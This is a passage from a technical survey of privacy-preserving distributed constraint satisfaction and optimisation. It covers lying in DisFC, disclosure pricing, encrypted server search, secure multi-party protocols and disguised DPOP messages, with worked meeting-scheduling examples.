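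The list reveals a complete row of the queen's half of the constraint. Anyone who knows chess can tell from the missing cells, which are the top row, the left column and a diagonal, that the other piece is a queen on cell 1. Most constraints are less regular than chess moves, but observers can combine rows with refusals. Suppose an agent with options a to e receives such a row from its neighbour, and then tells the neighbour that only a, b and d remain open. If the neighbour objects, its current value must be c or e, so the row belongs to one of those two.

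Brito and colleagues compared the algorithms on random problems with 15 agents and ten values each, using 100 problems per setting. They measured privacy by entropy, and time by the number of constraint checks that agents could not run in parallel. On the sparser problems, the one-phase and two-phase versions of ABT each needed more than twice as many checks as plain ABT. The one-phase version never revealed more about the constraints than plain ABT, and the paper also proves this. The two-phase version sometimes did on the hardest problems, because it entered its second phase so often. DisFC was the slowest and hid the final values best, but it hid constraints poorly. When 40 per cent or more of the value pairs were forbidden, agents in its two-phase version could fully work out most of the constraints.

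### Lies with a deadline

In *Distributed Forward Checking May Lie for Privacy*, Brito and Meseguer (2007) tried to repair DisFC by letting agents send false rows. An agent with d real options pretends to have k more. When it takes a real option, it sends its neighbours true rows listing the options still open to them, and when it takes a pretend one, it makes the rows up.

To keep the search correct, an agent that lies must soon switch to a real option, or backtrack if it has none left. Its deadline must be shorter than the time without messages after which the system treats the search as finished. Correcting a lie always involves sending a message, so the search can't end while a lie stands. A lie also can't make a solvable problem look unsolvable, because an agent declares failure only when it has ruled out all its options without relying on the value of any agent above it. If it ruled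 out any of them because of a lie, the failure depends on the liar's value, and the agent sends the liar a nogood instead.

How much the lies hide depends on whether the problem has a solution. If it does, a neighbour can be sure only that the last list it received was true. With ten options, that list is one row of a 10 × 10 table, in an unknown position, which leaves about 10 × 2⁹⁰, or 10²⁸, possible tables. If there is no solution, the agent that discovers this has tried every real option, so its neighbours have received all ten true rows. If five lies are mixed in and all fifteen rows are different, there are 3,003 ways to choose which ten are real.

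Brito and Meseguer counted the tables that remained possible in random problems with 15 agents and ten values, taking the best-informed agent in each problem and averaging over ten problems:

| Share of value pairs forbidden | No lies | 1 lie | 3 lies | 5 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (solvable) | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 0.5 (solvable) | 1 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 0.6 (unsolvable) | 1 | 3.3 | 20 | 221 |
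| 0.9 (unsolvable) | 1 | 3.3 | 25 | 426 |

A value of 1 means that some agent could reconstruct a neighbour's half of the constraint exactly. One lie gives enough protection in the solvable problems. In the unsolvable ones, even five lies leave the best-informed agent with only a few hundred candidates for that half, though the median agent still has about 10³⁰.

Lying adds search, because no work that builds on a pretend option can lead to a solution. Brito and Meseguer estimate that solving a problem with 1, 3 or 5 lies takes as many messages and constraint checks as solving one with 11, 13 or 15 values per agent instead of ten. The increase was largest on the hardest problems.

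Their count also assumes that a neighbour cannot tell which lists were lies, but in some positions it can. An agent normally changes its value only because another agent has objected or a higher-ranking agent has changed its own value. So if a top-ranking agent has only one neighbour and withdraws a list that the neighbour never objected to, the neighbour knows that the list was false.

### How much to put in an answer

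Withholding constraints does not protect privacy in meeting scheduling. In *Privacy in Distributed Meeting Scheduling*, Brito and Meseguer attribute this to the form of the constraints. Two people attending the same meeting already know that they must choose the same slot, and the information they want to hide is in their calendars.

An agent can still choose how much information an answer contains. In *Possibilistic reasoning and privacy/efficiency tradeoffs in multi-agent systems*, Wallace, Freuder and Minca studied two kinds of answer to a meeting proposal, a plain yes or no and one that lists the meetings that clash with it. Their agents also reason about what another agent's calendar could contain, which lets them learn a good deal from a plain no.

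Suppose Ann has one appointment, at the north office or the south office, in one of five hourly slots from nine to one o'clock. She needs a free slot to cross town between the offices. Ben knows all this, so he considers ten possible appointments. He proposes meeting at eleven at the north office, and she refuses. Her appointment must then be at eleven in either office, or at ten or twelve in the south, which leaves four possibilities, compared with one if she had named the appointment.

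None of the four cases clashes with nine o'clock in the south, so Ben can propose that next and be certain Ann will accept. If he had drawn no inference and proposed ten o'clock in the north, she would have refused in two of the four cases. Wallace and Freuder describe the general problem as a trade-off between privacy and efficiency, because the information agents withhold could have shortened the search. Here Ben saves a round by reasoning about Ann's calendar without her consent.

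When people rate their options, solution quality becomes part of the trade-off between efficiency and privacy. *Multi-agent meeting scheduling with preferences*, by Franzin, Freuder and colleagues, studied how the three affect each other. The journal version, *Multi-agent constraint systems with preferences*, by Franzin, Rossi and colleagues, used two definitions of a good solution. Fuzzy optimality judges an option by the lowest rating anyone gives it. Pareto optimality only requires that no other option is better for someone and worse for nobody.

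A small case shows why the three quantities conflict. Ann, Ben and Cho rate Tuesday 9, 3 and 9 out of ten, and Wednesday 6, 6 and 5. Both days are Pareto optimal, but Wednesday is better by the fuzzy standard because its lowest rating is 5 and Tuesday's is 3. If the group takes the first day that everyone can make, it might settle on Tuesday after three yeses. To find Wednesday, the group could ask who rates each day at least 10, then at least 9, and so on down. That takes six rounds and reveals five of the six ratings exactly. Asking only who rates each day at least 5 would have picked Wednesday and revealed much less, but the group could not have known in advance to use that threshold.

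### Putting a price on each answer

The agents described so far in this section follow fixed rules about what to reveal, whereas those of Silaghi and Faltings in the previous section weigh each revelation against the value of a solution. *Privacy for DisCSP-based Modeling in Multi-Agent Planning*, also by Silaghi and Faltings, compares this to an auction in which all bidders pay their last bid. An agent cannot recover the privacy it has already lost, so only the further loss should count. In 2008 Doshi, Matsui, Silaghi and colleagues combined privacy and solution cost into a single criterion for optimisation problems.

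Savaux, Vion and colleagues (2016), in *Utilitarian Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, argue that a standard DCOP cannot treat privacy as one more cost. Agents incur the cost of a solution once, when they accept it, so the best cost found so far falls as the search goes on. They lose privacy with every proposal, accepted or not, so their privacy loss can only grow. The privacy lost for the same solution therefore depends on how the agents reached it.

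In their example, three students choose a city to meet in. One of them lives in Berlin and would pay $120 to travel to London or $190 to Rome. This student values keeping the first figure secret at $100 and the second at $10. If the student has already proposed London and then proposes Rome, the total privacy loss is $110, because the London figure has already been revealed. But an algorithm that treats privacy as part of the solution's cost, and gives it priority, would count the change as an improvement from $100 to $10.

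*Distributed Constraint Problems for Utilitarian Agents with Privacy Concerns, Recast as POMDPs* (Savaux, Vion and colleagues, 2017) gives a decision rule for satisfaction problems. Each agent has a reward for reaching agreement and a privacy cost for each revelation. Before proposing a value, it estimates the total privacy cost of completing the search, and it quits if the estimate is at least as high as the reward. The estimate depends on the probability that a proposal leads to agreement, which the agent learns from earlier searches or, if there are none, takes to be 0.5.

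Take a professor who is arranging a meeting with two students. Revealing whether eight o'clock is possible costs the professor 1, ten o'clock costs 2 and two o'clock costs 4. A meeting is worth 4. The first proposal may settle things, or the second, or the professor may have to reveal all three:

expected cost = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (1 + 2) + 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 3.

That is less than 4, so the professor proposes eight o'clock. If a student refuses, the estimate becomes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 5, and the professor quits.

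The second estimate includes the 1 that the professor has already lost, which Silaghi and Faltings would leave out. If the meeting were worth 4.5, the professor would still quit after the refusal and end up with −1, although by the rule's estimate continuing would have given 4.5 − 5 = −0.5.

### Planning under uncertainty

Savaux and colleagues treat each agent's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning for an agent that cannot see the whole situation and looks for the best action given the probability it assigns to each possibility. The state covers the values and nogoods the agent has received, what it knows of the others' secrets, and what it has itself revealed. The actions are its messages and its private reasoning. They use the chance that a proposal succeeds in place of the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

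The recasting shows what the best behaviour would be, and the professor's rule falls short of it. The estimate of 3 depends on the order of the proposals. Starting with two o'clock gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 7 = 5.25, and the professor would never begin. The estimate also assumes that the last proposal succeeds. If each proposal has an even chance of success, all three fail one time in eight, so working through the whole list is worth 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. A planner that looked ahead would instead propose eight o'clock and stop if anyone refused, which is worth 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1.

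Savaux and colleagues don't solve the POMDP, however. They aimed to change the existing algorithms as little as possible and did not try to guarantee the best policy. In their experiments they also assumed truthful messages, which excludes the kind of lying that Brito and Meseguer allow.

### DBOU and DSAU

For optimisation problems, Savaux and colleagues adapted two local search methods, in which agents start with random values and try to improve them. In distributed breakout (DBO), only one agent in a neighbourhood changes at a time, and the agents put more weight on violated constraints when they get stuck. In DSA, all agents may change in the same round. DBOU and DSAU add privacy prices to these methods. An agent switches only if its estimated cost falls. The estimate is the average cost of the options it has revealed, any of which might become the final choice, plus the price of revealing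 them.

The student from Brussels starts with Rome, where travel costs 230 and revealing that costs 10, for a total of 240. London would cost only 40 to reach but 80 to reveal, so the estimate after switching is (230 + 40)/2 + 10 + 80 = 225, and the student switches. The student from Paris starts with London at 70 + 80 = 150 and stays there, because trying Madrid would raise the estimate to (70 + 230)/2 + 80 + 20 = 250. All three students end up in London, the cheapest city for the group. If they had each tried every city, they would have lost another 60, 40 and 30 in privacy.

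The 2017 experiments used randomly generated meeting problems, with prices from 0 to 9 and averages over 50 problems. These are the average privacy losses per agent for ten agents, with half of the combinations forbidden. The table also includes ADOPT, the asynchronous algorithm from the previous section:

| Algorithm | 10 options, plain | 10 options, with prices | 40 options, plain | 40 options, with prices |
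|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBO | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| DSA | 8.4 | 3.0 | 20.0 | 7.6 |
| ADOPT | 8.8 | 4.2 | 20.0 | 10.7 |

Agents gave up at a loss of 20, and the plain versions of DSA and ADOPT reached that limit. The savings shrink when few combinations are forbidden. With 10 per cent forbidden and ten options, DSA and DSAU both lost 1.4. The figures for DBO and DSA concern constraint costs, while those for ADOPT concern proposed values, so the rows compare each algorithm only with its own variant.

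Solution quality hardly suffered in the 2016 experiments. With ten agents and ten options, the average solution cost per agent rose about 5 per cent, from 4.33 with DBO to 4.55 with DBOU, and was 5.11 with both DSA and DSAU. More recently, *Integrating domain and constraint privacy reasoning in the distributed stochastic algorithm* introduced DSAB, which combines DSA with a generalised form of breakout and handles constraint privacy more extensively.

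The results for satisfaction problems are harder to interpret, because an agent that quits early also loses little privacy. With ten agents, ten options and half of the combinations forbidden, pricing disclosure cut the privacy loss from 3.5 to 0.6 in a search where agents take turns, but only from 1.6 to 1.5 in ABT. Savaux and colleagues suggest that larger groups lost less because their agents gave up sooner, but don't report how many groups failed to agree on a meeting.

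### Can people name their price?

All of this depends on people being able to price their secrets. In the paper's example, a student would give up $2,000 to avoid admitting to being busy at ten, a figure taken from the salary of a second job. Few secrets have such an obvious monetary value. The experiments can't show whether people could price the others, because they used randomly generated prices.

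The prices also don't depend on who learns the information. Ann may not mind if Ben knows about a medical appointment but mind very much if her manager does, yet the model assigns the same price to both disclosures. Savaux and colleagues list prices that depend on the recipient as future work. Their rule also adds prices up, which Silaghi and Faltings had warned against.

The decision rule for satisfaction problems limits an agent's total privacy loss. Every outcome in the estimate costs at least as much as the next proposal, so an agent that goes ahead always keeps its total loss below its reward, measured in its own prices. But it may still reveal any single secret that costs less than the reward. DBOU and DSAU don't have even this limit, because their agents only compare the next option with the current one. Faltings, Léauté and Petcu object in *Privacy Guarantees through Distributed Constraint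 Satisfaction* that most algorithms for distributed constraint satisfaction don't guarantee the privacy of agents' variables and constraints, and putting prices on disclosure doesn't remove that objection.

Quitting also reveals information. If the professor leaves after the eight o'clock slot is refused, the students can infer that the other two slots are either impossible or have a high privacy cost to disclose, and the professor incurs no privacy cost for either slot.

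## Encrypted search for constraint satisfaction

Agents that weigh the loss of privacy before answering still reveal information when they judge the answer worth it. In 2002, Yokoo and colleagues proposed stronger protection, in which agents encrypt their constraints, give them to a group of outside servers, and take no part in the search. The servers run ordinary backtracking on constraints they can't read, and each agent gets back only the value of its own variable.

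The oracle test applies to the agents, so Ann may learn nothing about Ben's and Cho's values beyond what she can infer from her own. The test for the servers is stricter because they start out knowing nothing about the problem. For any k variables with m possible values each, a server must still give every assignment a probability of 1/mᵏ. In the three-person example, all eight joint choices must look equally likely to it. A server must not even learn that two people have the same value, which in a scheduling problem would suggest that they are meeting each other.

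### Encrypting the constraints

Three people need at least six servers: a search-controller, a value-selector for each variable, and two or more decryptors. Each decryptor holds part of an ElGamal private key. With the small numbers used earlier (p = 23, g = 2), one decryptor picks the secret 1 and the other picks 2. They publish 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, which anyone can multiply to get the public key, 8. To decrypt a pair (A, B), one computes A¹, the other computes A², and they divide B by both.

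Each agent then makes a table for each value it could choose, with a row for each variable and a column for each value. An entry is 1 if the two choices are compatible and z if they are not, where z is a publicly known number other than 1. If an agent cannot choose a value, for example because of a private appointment, it fills the other agents' rows of that table with z. In its own row, in the column for the value the table describes, it puts a label that only it can read.

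Ben knows both constraints, so his two tables can carry all the information, and Ann and Cho need only 1s and labels. These are Ben's tables before encryption:

| Row | If Ben picks 1: column 1 | If Ben picks 1: column 2 | If Ben picks 2: column 1 | If Ben picks 2: column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | z | 1 | 1 | z |
| Ben | label for 1 | 1 | 1 | label for 2 |
| Cho | z | 1 | z | z |

The agents encrypt every entry with a fresh random number, so nobody can tell an encrypted z from an encrypted 1. This also hides the constraint graph, because Cho's row in Ann's tables looks like any other even though Ann shares no constraint with Cho. But the agents post their tables for everyone to see, so Ann finds out that Cho takes part, and the scheme does not provide agent privacy.

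### Renaming the values

If the servers searched these tables as they stand, Ann's value-selector would know her value, so the agents first rename the values. Ann puts the columns of every table into the same secret order. She also multiplies every entry by a fresh encryption of 1, which changes how the entry looks but not what it contains. Ben and then Cho do the same with their own secret orders. Each agent knows only one of the three reorderings, so nobody knows the combined order. In this example it swaps the two columns, which are called left and right from now on.

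The decryptors open only the row with the owner's label in each table. The label for Ben's value 1 is now in the right column, so his value-selector receives that table under the name "right" without knowing that "right" means 1.

During the search, to check Ben's choice against Ann's, Ben's value-selector takes Ann's row from the table for his current value, re-randomises it and sends it to Ann's value-selector. Ann's value-selector picks the entry for her current value, re-randomises it and sends it to the search-controller. They also do this with the roles swapped, using Ben's row from Ann's table. Neither value-selector learns the other's choice. The search-controller multiplies the entries and gives the product to the decryptors. The product decrypts to 1 if the choices violate no constraint, and to z to the power of c if they violate c constraints.

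Suppose Ann and Ben both have the value 1, which their constraint forbids, and z is 4. Ben's table contributes an encrypted 4, say (2, 9), and Ann's contributes an encrypted 1, say (4, 18). The product is (8, 1) modulo 23. The decryptors compute 8¹ = 8 and 8² = 18, and then 1/(8 × 18) = 4. This is z, so the search-controller knows there is one violation and asks for another value.

The rest is plain backtracking. If every value-selector happens to try 1 before 2, the search goes like this:

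- With Ann at 1, Ben's 1 fails and his 2 passes.
- Cho's 1 and 2 both fail, and Ben has no values left.
- The search-controller goes back to Ann, whose value-selector moves to 2.
- Ben's 1 passes, Cho's 1 fails, and Cho's 2 passes.

After these seven checks, the value-selectors send the labels back to their owners, who read Ann 2, Ben 1 and Cho 2.

### What the servers can work out

The search-controller sees which checks pass and fail but never sees a value, not even a renamed one. Yokoo and colleagues argue that this does not help it guess the solution. With two variables and two values each, the search may succeed at once, after one change, after backtracking, or after backtracking and one more change. Because the value-selectors choose in random order, all four assignments remain equally likely whichever of these the search-controller sees.

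That argument covers the solution but not the constraints. In the run above, the search-controller learns that one pair of choices by Ann and Ben leaves Cho with no options. Because z is public, it can also see how many constraints were violated in each failed check. In 2002 Yokoo and colleagues claimed that the algorithm leaks no private information, but in the 2005 journal version they claim only that it leaks none "on the obtained solution".

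The scheme's privacy also depends on who colludes. The agents post their original tables publicly, so if all the decryptors collude, they can read every constraint. Adding decryptors makes this harder, since a single honest one is enough to prevent it. Ann could also collude with her value-selector, which holds all of her labels, each with its column name. If she reads the labels for it, the two learn the renaming, which all the variables share. They can then work out Ben's value if they get his column from his value-selector. Yokoo and colleagues left collusion between servers and agents for future work. They did consider giving all the jobs to a single server, which still couldn't read the values but could see whether two people had the same one.

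Setting up the search takes n²m² encryptions for n agents with m values each, which is 36 for Ann, Ben and Cho, and 22,500 for 15 agents with ten values. Each agent then re-randomises all the entries, which adds 337,500 operations in the larger problem. If every pair of the 15 agents shares a constraint, the value-selectors exchange 2,100 encrypted entries in each round of the search, and the number of rounds can reach mⁿ, or 10¹⁵. Yokoo and colleagues report no running times. They concede that their method requires much more communication than ordinary algorithms, and think this is hard to avoid if agents want privacy.

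### Doing without servers

Yokoo and colleagues had dismissed general-purpose protocols for secure computation as impractical because they require communication at every AND gate of a very large circuit. Silaghi (2003), in *Solving a distributed CSP with cryptographic multi-party computations*, used such a protocol anyway to avoid relying on trusted servers. His agents split their constraints into Shamir shares and do all the computing themselves. A coalition of fewer than half of them learns only what it can infer from the solution. Nissim and Zivan (2005) also moved work from servers towards the agents.

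Silaghi (2004), in *A suite of secure multi-party computation algorithms for solving distributed constraint satisfaction*, describes a simpler and faster version. The agents evaluate every joint assignment. For each one, they multiply the shared constraint entries to get p, which is 1 if the assignment is a solution and 0 otherwise. They then compute the position of the first solution on the list:

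position = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂(1 − p₁) + 3·p₃(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …

Only the first p that equals 1 contributes to the sum. For Ann, Ben and Cho, the list runs from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 2), and the only solution, (2, 1, 2), is sixth. Nobody sees the 6, because the agents hold only shares of it. They use these to compute shares of each person's value, which they reveal only to that person.

The cost depends on the number of joint assignments. The table applies Silaghi's formulas for multiplications and messages to chains like Ann–Ben–Cho, in which each person has one variable and shares a constraint with the next:

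| People | Options each | Joint assignments | Multiplications of secrets | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 618 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 54,834 |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20 million |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 100 billion | 13 trillion |

The 2003 version needs even more multiplications, by a factor of roughly the number of variables times the number of options, but much less memory, because the 2004 version stores data for every joint assignment. Silaghi estimated that computers with 256 MB of memory could handle a meeting with 100 participants and about 4,000 combinations of place and date. This would take around 300 rounds, with up to a billion messages in each.

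Léauté and Faltings timed a later version of the protocol in 2013, on a 2.2-GHz dual-core computer with 512-bit keys and a ten-minute limit. It could colour random graphs of up to six nodes with three colours (729 joint assignments), but timed out on larger graphs. In meeting scheduling with three agents and eight slots, it could handle four meetings (4,096 joint assignments). It probably handled more assignments with fewer agents partly because the number of messages grows with the square of the number of agents.

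### Picking one solution without revealing the others

Returning the first solution on a fixed list reveals too much. If Ann's variable comes first in the ordering and the first solution gives her 2, she knows that none of the four assignments with Ann at 1 is a solution. An oracle that returned only her own value would not have revealed that. Computing all the solutions also reveals too much. In 2001, Herlea and colleagues designed a protocol of this kind for scheduling a single meeting, and Silaghi objects that everyone learns which other times would have suited the whole group.

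Silaghi's agents therefore shuffle the problem before they search it. In the 2003 version, they form a chain and each secretly reorders the variables and their values, a method borrowed from a vote-counting protocol. They encrypt the shares with the Paillier scheme, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. This lets each agent add shares of zero, so that no agent can work out the new order by recognising its own shares when they return. After the search, the agents pass the result back along the chain to undo the reordering. The agents then know that the solution came first in an order that remains hidden from them.

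In 2004 Silaghi showed that this does not give every solution the same chance. In his example, three variables with three values each have the solutions (2, 2, 2), (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1), whose chances of coming first are 1/3, 1/4 and 5/12. The last is the most likely because it shares the fewest values with the others. A single answer reveals little, but someone who takes part in many searches with the same constraints could learn about the other solutions from how often each answer comes up. Silaghi proposes evaluating the assignments first and then shuffling the list of results, which makes every solution equally likely but usually requires sending more data through the chain.

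Léauté and Faltings object that every agent must know all the variables and their possible values to list the assignments. The protocol therefore does not protect agent privacy or topology privacy, though it protects constraints better than Yokoo's servers do.

### The timing leak

Evaluating everything avoids a leak that Faltings and colleagues pointed out, in which the time an encrypted search takes can reveal information. The search for Ann, Ben and Cho takes between two and eight checks, depending on the order in which the value-selectors try the values. If their constraints allowed everything, it would always take two. A longer search means that they have ruled something out, and the longer it takes, the tighter the constraints are likely to be. Anyone who can time the search or count its messages can infer this, including Ann, who sees nothing else of the search.

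Léauté and Faltings note that in meeting scheduling, the tightness of the constraints corresponds directly to how available the participants are. The running time reflects the whole group's availability, so in a large group it probably reveals little about any one member. But if a group replaces one person and schedules the same meetings again, comparing the two running times could reveal something about how busy the newcomer is.

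Silaghi's protocols avoid this leak because the agents carry out the same operations whatever the constraints contain. Padding every encrypted search to its maximum length would also avoid it, but would remove the advantage of searching. Léauté and Faltings instead use dynamic programming, whose running time also doesn't depend on how tight the constraints are. They accept search for applications in which people can tolerate the leak.

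Stopping early can reveal information in optimisation too. Silaghi extends his method to costs by looking for a solution with a total cost of 0, then 1, and so on. In the optimisation version of the example, the lowest cost is 5, so the agents would stop after the sixth round and everyone would know the total. To hide it, they have to continue up to the highest cost they would accept. If they accept any cost below 15, which covers every assignment, they need 15 rounds.

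### Feasible-set privacy

*Multi-Agent Distributed Optimization With Feasible Set Privacy* (Meel and Ulukus, 2025) addresses a narrower problem, with guarantees that hold even against unlimited computing power, unlike those of encryption. All agents know the options and their scores, and each keeps secret only its feasible set, the options it can accept. The agents want to find the best-scoring options that all of them can accept. One agent, the leader, runs the search and may learn only what these options reveal.

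Suppose Ann leads, and she and Ben are choosing among four slots. They agree that slots 1 and 2 are equally good, slot 3 is worse and slot 4 is worst. Ann can make 1, 2 and 4, and Ben can make 2, 3 and 4. Ben stores his availability as the list 0, 1, 1, 1 in two separate databases.

Ann first asks how many of slots 1 and 2 suit Ben. She sends one database four random numbers, one for each slot, say 3, 0, 4, 2. She sends the other database the same numbers with 1 added to those for slots 1 and 2, so 4, 1, 4, 2. Each database adds up the numbers for the slots in which Ben is free, plus a random number that the two databases share, say 2. The answers, modulo 5, are 3 and 4. The difference is 1, so one of the two slots suits him. She then asks about slot 1 alone in the same way and gets a difference of 0, so they meet in slot 2.

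Each database has received only random numbers. Ann hasn't learned that Ben is also free in slot 4, as she would have if they had first computed all their common slots. By Meel and Ulukus's formulas, Ann sends and receives a total of 20 numbers for the two questions, whereas computing the common slots would have taken 30.

With more agents, the messages can travel in a ring, where each agent's databases add their own random numbers and pass the result to the next agent, or in a star, where the leader contacts each of the other agents directly. In an example with four agents, ten options and two databases per agent, the ring requires sending 54 numbers and the star 264. Finding all the common options requires 80 and 330 respectively. Each number is from 0 to 4, so all 54 together take up less space than one ElGamal ciphertext with a secure key.

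The search goes through the scores from best to worst, so its length varies, as it does in Yokoo's scheme. In the ring, this reveals nothing more, because the number of rounds depends only on the winning score, which everyone learns anyway. In the star, the leader skips any score that none of its own options have, so the others might learn something about the leader's feasible set by counting the rounds.

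The guarantee assumes no collusion instead of limited computing power. Anyone who compares the messages Ann sends to Ben's two databases can subtract one from the other and see which slots she asked about. Ben owns both databases, so Ann's privacy depends on his not comparing the messages. The agents must also not collude with each other.

The method also suits a single shared decision better than a network of constraints. To handle several variables, the agents would have to treat every joint assignment as one option, and the ring can require up to twice as many numbers as the number of agents times the number of options. With ten agents and ten values each, that is 200 billion numbers. The scores must also be public, but Ann is not supposed to see the cost of Ben and Cho's choices.

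## Dynamic programming with hidden messages: SSDPOP and the P-DPOP family

To choose well, Ann only needs to know the lowest total cost the group can reach with each of her options, not the separate costs of Ben and Cho's choices. Dynamic programming computes these totals, working inwards from the agents furthest from her. The best-known distributed version is DPOP, which Petcu and Faltings presented in 2005 in *A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization*.

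The agents first arrange themselves in a pseudo-tree. They elect a root, which passes a token to one of its neighbours. An agent that receives the token for the first time treats the sender as its parent and passes the token to a neighbour that hasn't had it yet. When no such neighbour is left, it returns the token to its parent. Any constraint that doesn't link a parent and a child is a back edge, linking an agent to one higher up on the same branch. No constraint connects two different branches, so agents on different branches can work at the same time.

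Then the tables travel up the tree. With Ann as the root of the three-person chain, Cho starts by working out the lowest Ben–Cho cost for each of Ben's options, which is 3 if Ben picks 1 and 7 if he picks 2. Ben adds his own constraint with Ann and keeps the lower total in each row:

| | Ben picks 1 | Ben picks 2 | Ben sends Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann picks 1 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 + 7 = 8 | 8 |
| Ann picks 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 6 + 7 = 13 | 5 |

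Ann picks 2 and tells Ben. He looks up his best reply, which is 1, and tells Cho, who picks 2.

That took four messages, and the number grows only linearly with the number of agents, but the tables can grow exponentially. If Ann and Cho also shared a constraint, Cho's best reply would depend on both Ann and Ben, and Cho's table would need an entry for every combination of their values. In general, a table has dʷ entries, where d is the number of options and w is the number of higher variables that the sender's part of the tree depends on. The largest w in the tree is its induced width. A ring has width 2 however many agents are in it, but if every pair of n agents shares a constraint, the width is n − 1. Finding the tree with the smallest width is NP-hard, so the agents use whichever tree the token traces.

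Petcu and Faltings tested DPOP on scheduling meetings in an organisation with a hierarchy of departments, which produces sparse constraint graphs. The largest problem had 200 agents, 101 meetings and eight time slots. DPOP solved it with 610 messages, the largest of which had 8⁶ entries, or about 262,000. The previous record for a complete distributed algorithm was ADOPT's 33 agents and 12 meetings.

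### What two totals give away

As before, Ann can infer from the 8 and the 5 that the lowest Ben–Cho cost is exactly 3 when Ben picks 1 and at least 7 when he picks 2. She can do this without knowing that Cho exists, because the two totals include the costs beyond Ben, whoever they involve.

Agents at the bottom of the tree are more exposed, as Greenstadt and colleagues found for chains, because their tables contain only their own costs. Suppose Cho also has a private cost of 2 for option 2, because it would mean moving an appointment. Cho then sends Ben min(4, 3 + 2) = 4 and min(7, 8 + 2) = 7. Ben knows the constraint they share, so he can infer that option 1 has no private cost for Cho and that option 2 has a private cost of at least 1.

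Smith, Grosz and Greenstadt (2007), in *SSDPOP*, added a secret-sharing phase to DPOP to reduce its privacy loss. Secret sharing lets agents add several people's costs together before anyone reads any of them. According to Faltings and colleagues, this removes a major source of leakage from DPOP but not all leakage, so SSDPOP can't guarantee that a particular cost of Cho's will stay secret. It also assumes that everyone knows the constraint graph, which rules out agent and topology privacy. The extra phase adds to DPOP's ordinary work, and the tables still grow exponentially with the induced width.

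The other phases of DPOP also leak private information. While building the tree, agents learn the identities of all their ancestors, including those they share no constraint with. As agents send the chosen values down the tree, they learn the value of every variable that appeared in their tables.

### Codenames and random offsets

In 2008, Faltings and colleagues proposed P-DPOP, which keeps DPOP's structure and disguises its messages. Léauté and Faltings later improved it and added two stronger versions. They chose DPOP partly because agents can run it by talking only to their neighbours, as agent privacy requires. Greenstadt and colleagues had found that arranging agents in a tree leaks more information than arranging them in a chain, but Léauté and Faltings reply that this is true only if everyone knows the tree and therefore whose costs are in each table.

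The agents must elect a root without revealing who it is. Each one starts with a random-looking number and repeatedly passes on the highest number it has seen, until one agent finds that the highest is its own. A neighbour that received the winning number in the first round would know whose it was, so the agents send false, lower numbers at first, and each switches to its real number at a random moment.

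The disguise for the tables works on back edges, so the example needs one between Ann and Cho. Their constraint costs 0 if both pick 1, 1 if both pick 2, 3 if Ann picks 1 and Cho 2, and 2 if Ann picks 2 and Cho 1. Ann is the root, Ben is below her, and Cho is below Ben. Cho's table now depends on both Ann's and Ben's choices, and it has to pass through Ben, who should learn nothing about the Ann–Cho constraint.

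Ann sends Cho a codename for her variable, codenames for her options and a large random number for each option, over a channel that Ben can't read. Her option 1 becomes β, with an offset of 517, and her option 2 becomes α, with an offset of 846. Cho replaces the names and adds the offsets:

| | Plain: Ann picks 1 | Plain: Ann picks 2 | Sent: α | Sent: β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben picks 1 | 4 | 4 | 850 | 521 |
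| Ben picks 2 | 7 | 9 | 855 | 524 |

From the plain table, Ben could have worked out that the Ann–Cho cost is 0 when both pick 1 and 1 when both pick 2. In the disguised table, he can't compare the two columns because they have different offsets. He can still find his best reply, because the two entries within a column have the same offset. He adds his own constraint with Ann, takes the lower entry in each column, and passes the result up. Ann subtracts the offsets and finds that her options lead to totals of 8 and 6.

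Ben can still learn something by comparing entries within a column. They differ by 5 under α and by 3 under β. Since he knows his own constraint with Cho, he can infer that the hidden costs favour option 2 for Cho in one case and option 1 in the other, by at least 1 each time. He doesn't know which of Ann's options α and β stand for, or even that the hidden variable is hers.

The offsets here are too small for real use, because an entry of 850 shows that the offset is at most 850. Faltings and colleagues bound what someone can learn about a cost of at most 2ˡ after seeing k disguised copies of it, each with a separate offset of up to 2ᵐ:

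leak ≤ k · log₂(1 + 2ˡ⁻ᵐ) bits.

For costs up to 16 and offsets up to 1,024, the bound is about 0.02 bits per copy. For the 128-bit offsets that Léauté and Faltings used, it is less than 10⁻³⁷ bits. The bound doesn't cover differences between entries in the same column, because the offset cancels out.

### One codename or several

In P-DPOP, Ann gives the same codename to everyone she shares a constraint with, so Ben would recognise it in Cho's table and learn that someone below him also has a constraint with her. In the variant P-DPOP+, she gives each neighbour a different codename, which hides this from him.

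Codenames make the tables larger. Ben no longer knows that the hidden variable is Ann's, so he treats it as a separate variable and sends her four entries instead of two. In the worst case, a variable appears in the same table under as many codenames as it has neighbours, and each codename multiplies the number of entries by d.

Ann also learns more from the extra entries. They amount to totals for impossible cases, in which Ben thinks she has picked one option and Cho thinks she has picked the other. After removing the offsets, she reads 9 and 6 for these cases. Combining these with the real totals of 8 and 6, she can work out that if she picks 1, the lowest cost on Cho's side is exactly 4 when Ben picks 1 and exactly 7 when he picks 2. From the real totals alone, she would only have known that these costs are at least 3 and at least 7. So P-DPOP+ hides more of the graph from Ben but can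 reveal more of the costs to Ann.

### Where the disguise fails

Offsets need a back edge, because an agent further up the tree has to subtract them. The original chain has no back edge, so Ann receives the 8 and the 5 exactly as in plain DPOP. Her inference from these two totals shows that a tree-shaped constraint graph doesn't protect constraint privacy by itself. Faltings and colleagues had argued that it does, since agents hear only from their direct neighbours.

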